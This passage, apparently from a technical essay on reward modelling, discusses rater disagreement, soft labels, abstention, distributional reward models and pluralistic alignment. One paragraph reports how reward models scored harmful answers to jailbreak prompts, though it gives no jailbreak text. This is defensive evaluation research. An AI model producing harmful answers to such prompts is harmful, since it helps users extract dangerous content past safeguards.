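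Another problem with the comparison in Lv and colleagues is that the test labels come from majority votes, which contain less noise than single labels. Under the normal assumptions above, a perfect model of the shared judgment would match the majority of three experts about 85 percent of the time. Their best model chose the preferred report on 65.68 percent of test pairs. That is close to 71.4 percent but about 19 points below 85 percent, so there is little reason to attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

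These ceilings don't measure R_e, because they concern what people choose rather than what is true. Suppose the visible cues barely predict accuracy, with an R_e of 0.2, but every rater reliably prefers the more polished response. The raters agree on every pair but are right only 56 percent of the time, even if polish is the best cue available. Now suppose the cues determine accuracy completely and raters weight them correctly, but with a consistency of only 0.64. They agree on just 63 percent of pairs, although a reward model trained on enough of their labels could be right every time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that even aggregated labels are not the true answers, and that it is unclear how far they are from the truth.

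### Ties, soft labels and abstention

When a pair has no clear winner, the simplest response is to let raters report a tie. Lv and colleagues decided against this because their pilot studies suggested that ties made the borderline pairs the noisiest part of the dataset. They forced a choice and relied on having several experts judge each pair, so the individual votes still show when a pair was close. A developer loses that information by keeping only the majority's choice, or by forcing a choice with only one rater per pair.

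A soft label preserves disagreement among raters by recording the share who chose each response. If six in ten raters prefer A to B, the training target is 0.6, and the Bradley-Terry penalty is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A majority label records only that A won, so training keeps increasing A's lead with no natural stopping point. Training on every individual label has the same effect as training on the soft label, apart from each pair's weight. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that models trained on majority-vote labels from a hate-speech dataset were overconfident, mainly at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts. The paper extends this result to reward models only as a hypothesis.

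Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on majority labels with models trained on all the individual labels. Using all the labels lowered the average predicted probability of the favored response from 0.79 to 0.67 on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The models became less confident in general, but their score gaps still didn't show which pairs divided people. A score gap near zero can mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the raters strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other. The soft label is 0.5 in both cases.

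A reward model can also abstain after training. Wang and colleagues built a model that draws 32 possible scores for each response instead of one. If response A scores higher than response B in nearly every draw, the choice is fairly certain, and if A scores higher only half the time, the model has no basis for choosing. Dropping the 30 percent of pairs with the greatest uncertainty raised accuracy on a helpfulness benchmark from 80.8 to 88.1 percent. On five sets of tasks with checkable answers, the average gain was only 2.8 points.

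Abstention is useful if the developer has something better to do with the difficult pairs, such as sending them to a specialist. An ordinary reward model can also abstain when two scores are close, so these gains alone don't show that a developer needs a distribution of scores.

### Reward models that output a distribution

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed giving each response a distribution of scores. They were concerned with "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received.

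In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly high-income customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for students from low-income families. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 80 percent of users lose one unit of convenience when the chatbot mentions it, and 20 percent gain twenty units. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but four fifths of them label the response without it as better.

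Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response. This ranking ignores how strongly each person prefers a response. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But the standard method does rank responses by average benefit if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. A reward model can therefore usually average out a rater's inconsistency, but not real conflicts between people's interests.

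Their alternative gives each response a mean score μ and a spread σ. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. The spread is meant to reflect hidden context and so should remain even with unlimited data.

They tested both versions on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models were not given each label's purpose. With the normal version, the response itself explained 53 percent of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89 percent on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data. The models' scores could therefore be used to detect that the combined labels followed more than one standard.

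The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of an AI system. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1 percent of these prompts. The version with a fixed set of scores did worse when the researchers used its mean score (32.1 percent), but the rate fell to 13.4 percent when they used the score at the 1st percentile of each distribution. That score is very low for a harmful answer that would please one group of raters and appall the other. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, two points below the standard model's. Using this low score suits dangerous requests, but it could also suppress a good answer that a few people dislike.

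Zhang and colleagues later improved the training by using every annotator's label, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. Given one pair that strongly divided annotators and one on which they agreed, their normal model correctly identified the divided pair 61.5 percent of the time on MultiPref. A standard model did so 45.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, although the two models were equally accurate at predicting choices. A developer who relied on the new model would still misidentify many pairs.

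Spreads are hard to learn from choices alone because a 60 percent preference can reflect a small lead with little spread or a large lead with a lot of spread. Doubling every mean and every spread in the formula leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* therefore adds coarse quality labels for individual responses, which help determine the scale.

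A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent a split between raters who love a response and raters who hate it. Wang and colleagues' model can produce several peaks, and did so for 37.6 percent of responses whose helpfulness ratings were close together and 63.2 percent of those with both low and high ratings. Its distributions were closer to people's helpfulness ratings than a single distribution used for every response. For correctness, the single distribution was closer on two of three measures. Using the spread to choose among 32 answers raised accuracy by just 0.16 points.

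A response may have a wide spread because the prompt is ambiguous, because raters couldn't check a claim, or because people have different tastes. The spread alone doesn't show which, and the developer needs to know before deciding what to do.

### Getting the missing information

If the prompt is ambiguous, the system can ask what the user meant. Suppose two readings are equally likely, and a correct answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average, so asking is better whenever the inconvenience of clarifying reduces the value to the user by less than 0.5.

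Preference data can discourage clarifying questions. The usual comparison ends before the user replies, so a judge sees the delay a question causes but not the better answer that would follow. Zhang and colleagues' evidence for this comes from AI judges. On ambiguous prompts, one judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification. In six highly divisive cases from a benchmark called WildBench, the response that asked a question lost five times. Covering several readings is often sensible, but it becomes long-winded when there are many. Developers could test questions more fairly by having raters judge the whole conversation, including the user's reply and the system's next answer.

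If the missing information is a fact that a program can check, such as a final answer in mathematics, developers can reward the system directly for getting it right. This removes the rater's inconsistency from the reward, though the check itself may have faults. Developers can reward forecasts in a similar way, but only after the outcome is known.

Long research reports have no such check. Lv and colleagues instead trained a model to write a separate grading rubric for each question, mainly by rewarding rubrics that ranked the experts' preferred report higher. An AI judge applied the rubrics. They ranked the preferred report higher more often than general rubrics written by people did (65.7 against 48.8 percent). A research system trained with them scored 49.3 on a benchmark, compared with 42.9 for one trained with general rubrics. The rubrics make a vague overall judgment more explicit,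 but the model still learns them from the experts' choices, including any mistakes the experts share.

### Why filtering fails when users differ

Noise filtering assumes that the dissenting label is a mistake. Suppose 70 percent of users want detailed answers, 30 percent want brief ones, and everyone always chooses accordingly. Their labels look exactly like those of a population that unanimously wants detail but flips 30 percent of its choices at random. A noise correction with a flip rate of 30 percent would therefore infer a unanimous preference for detail that doesn't exist. Majority voting and discarding unlikely labels also push the reward model toward the majority's preference.

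Retests can distinguish the two populations. Raters who flip 30 percent of their choices at random will repeat 58 percent of their choices, while users with stable tastes will repeat all of theirs. A developer who removes raters before retesting them can't make this comparison for those raters.

Dropping every divided pair isn't a good alternative for training. Excluding samples with high disagreement, as the original release of HelpSteer2 did, makes the remaining labels cleaner but removes examples of requests where a system most needs to ask a question or offer a choice. Dropping them makes more sense in a benchmark that declares one winner per pair. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for general tests of AI systems, because a judge that always picks a winner penalizes one defensible way of responding.

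When raters' tastes really differ, a developer can model the differences. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes LoRe, a method that learns a small set of scoring functions from everyone's labels and gives each rater their own weights on them. The model can then use most of what it has learned for both a user who wants brief answers and one who wants detail. The PRISM results suggest that a few conversations may reveal little about one person's weights, so asking the user directly may work better at first.

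Sometimes one answer has to serve everyone, as in a public safety notice. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote but publishes the dissenting opinions. An AI system could similarly give one recommendation and explain the main objection to it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still select a single target from several acceptable answers.

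Choosing a fair compromise also requires information that most pooled datasets lack. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that, under some conditions, the best single policy maximizes the average reward across types of people, but finding it may require knowing which type of person gave each label. Developers should therefore keep an anonymous rater identifier with every label, even if they plan to train only one reward model.
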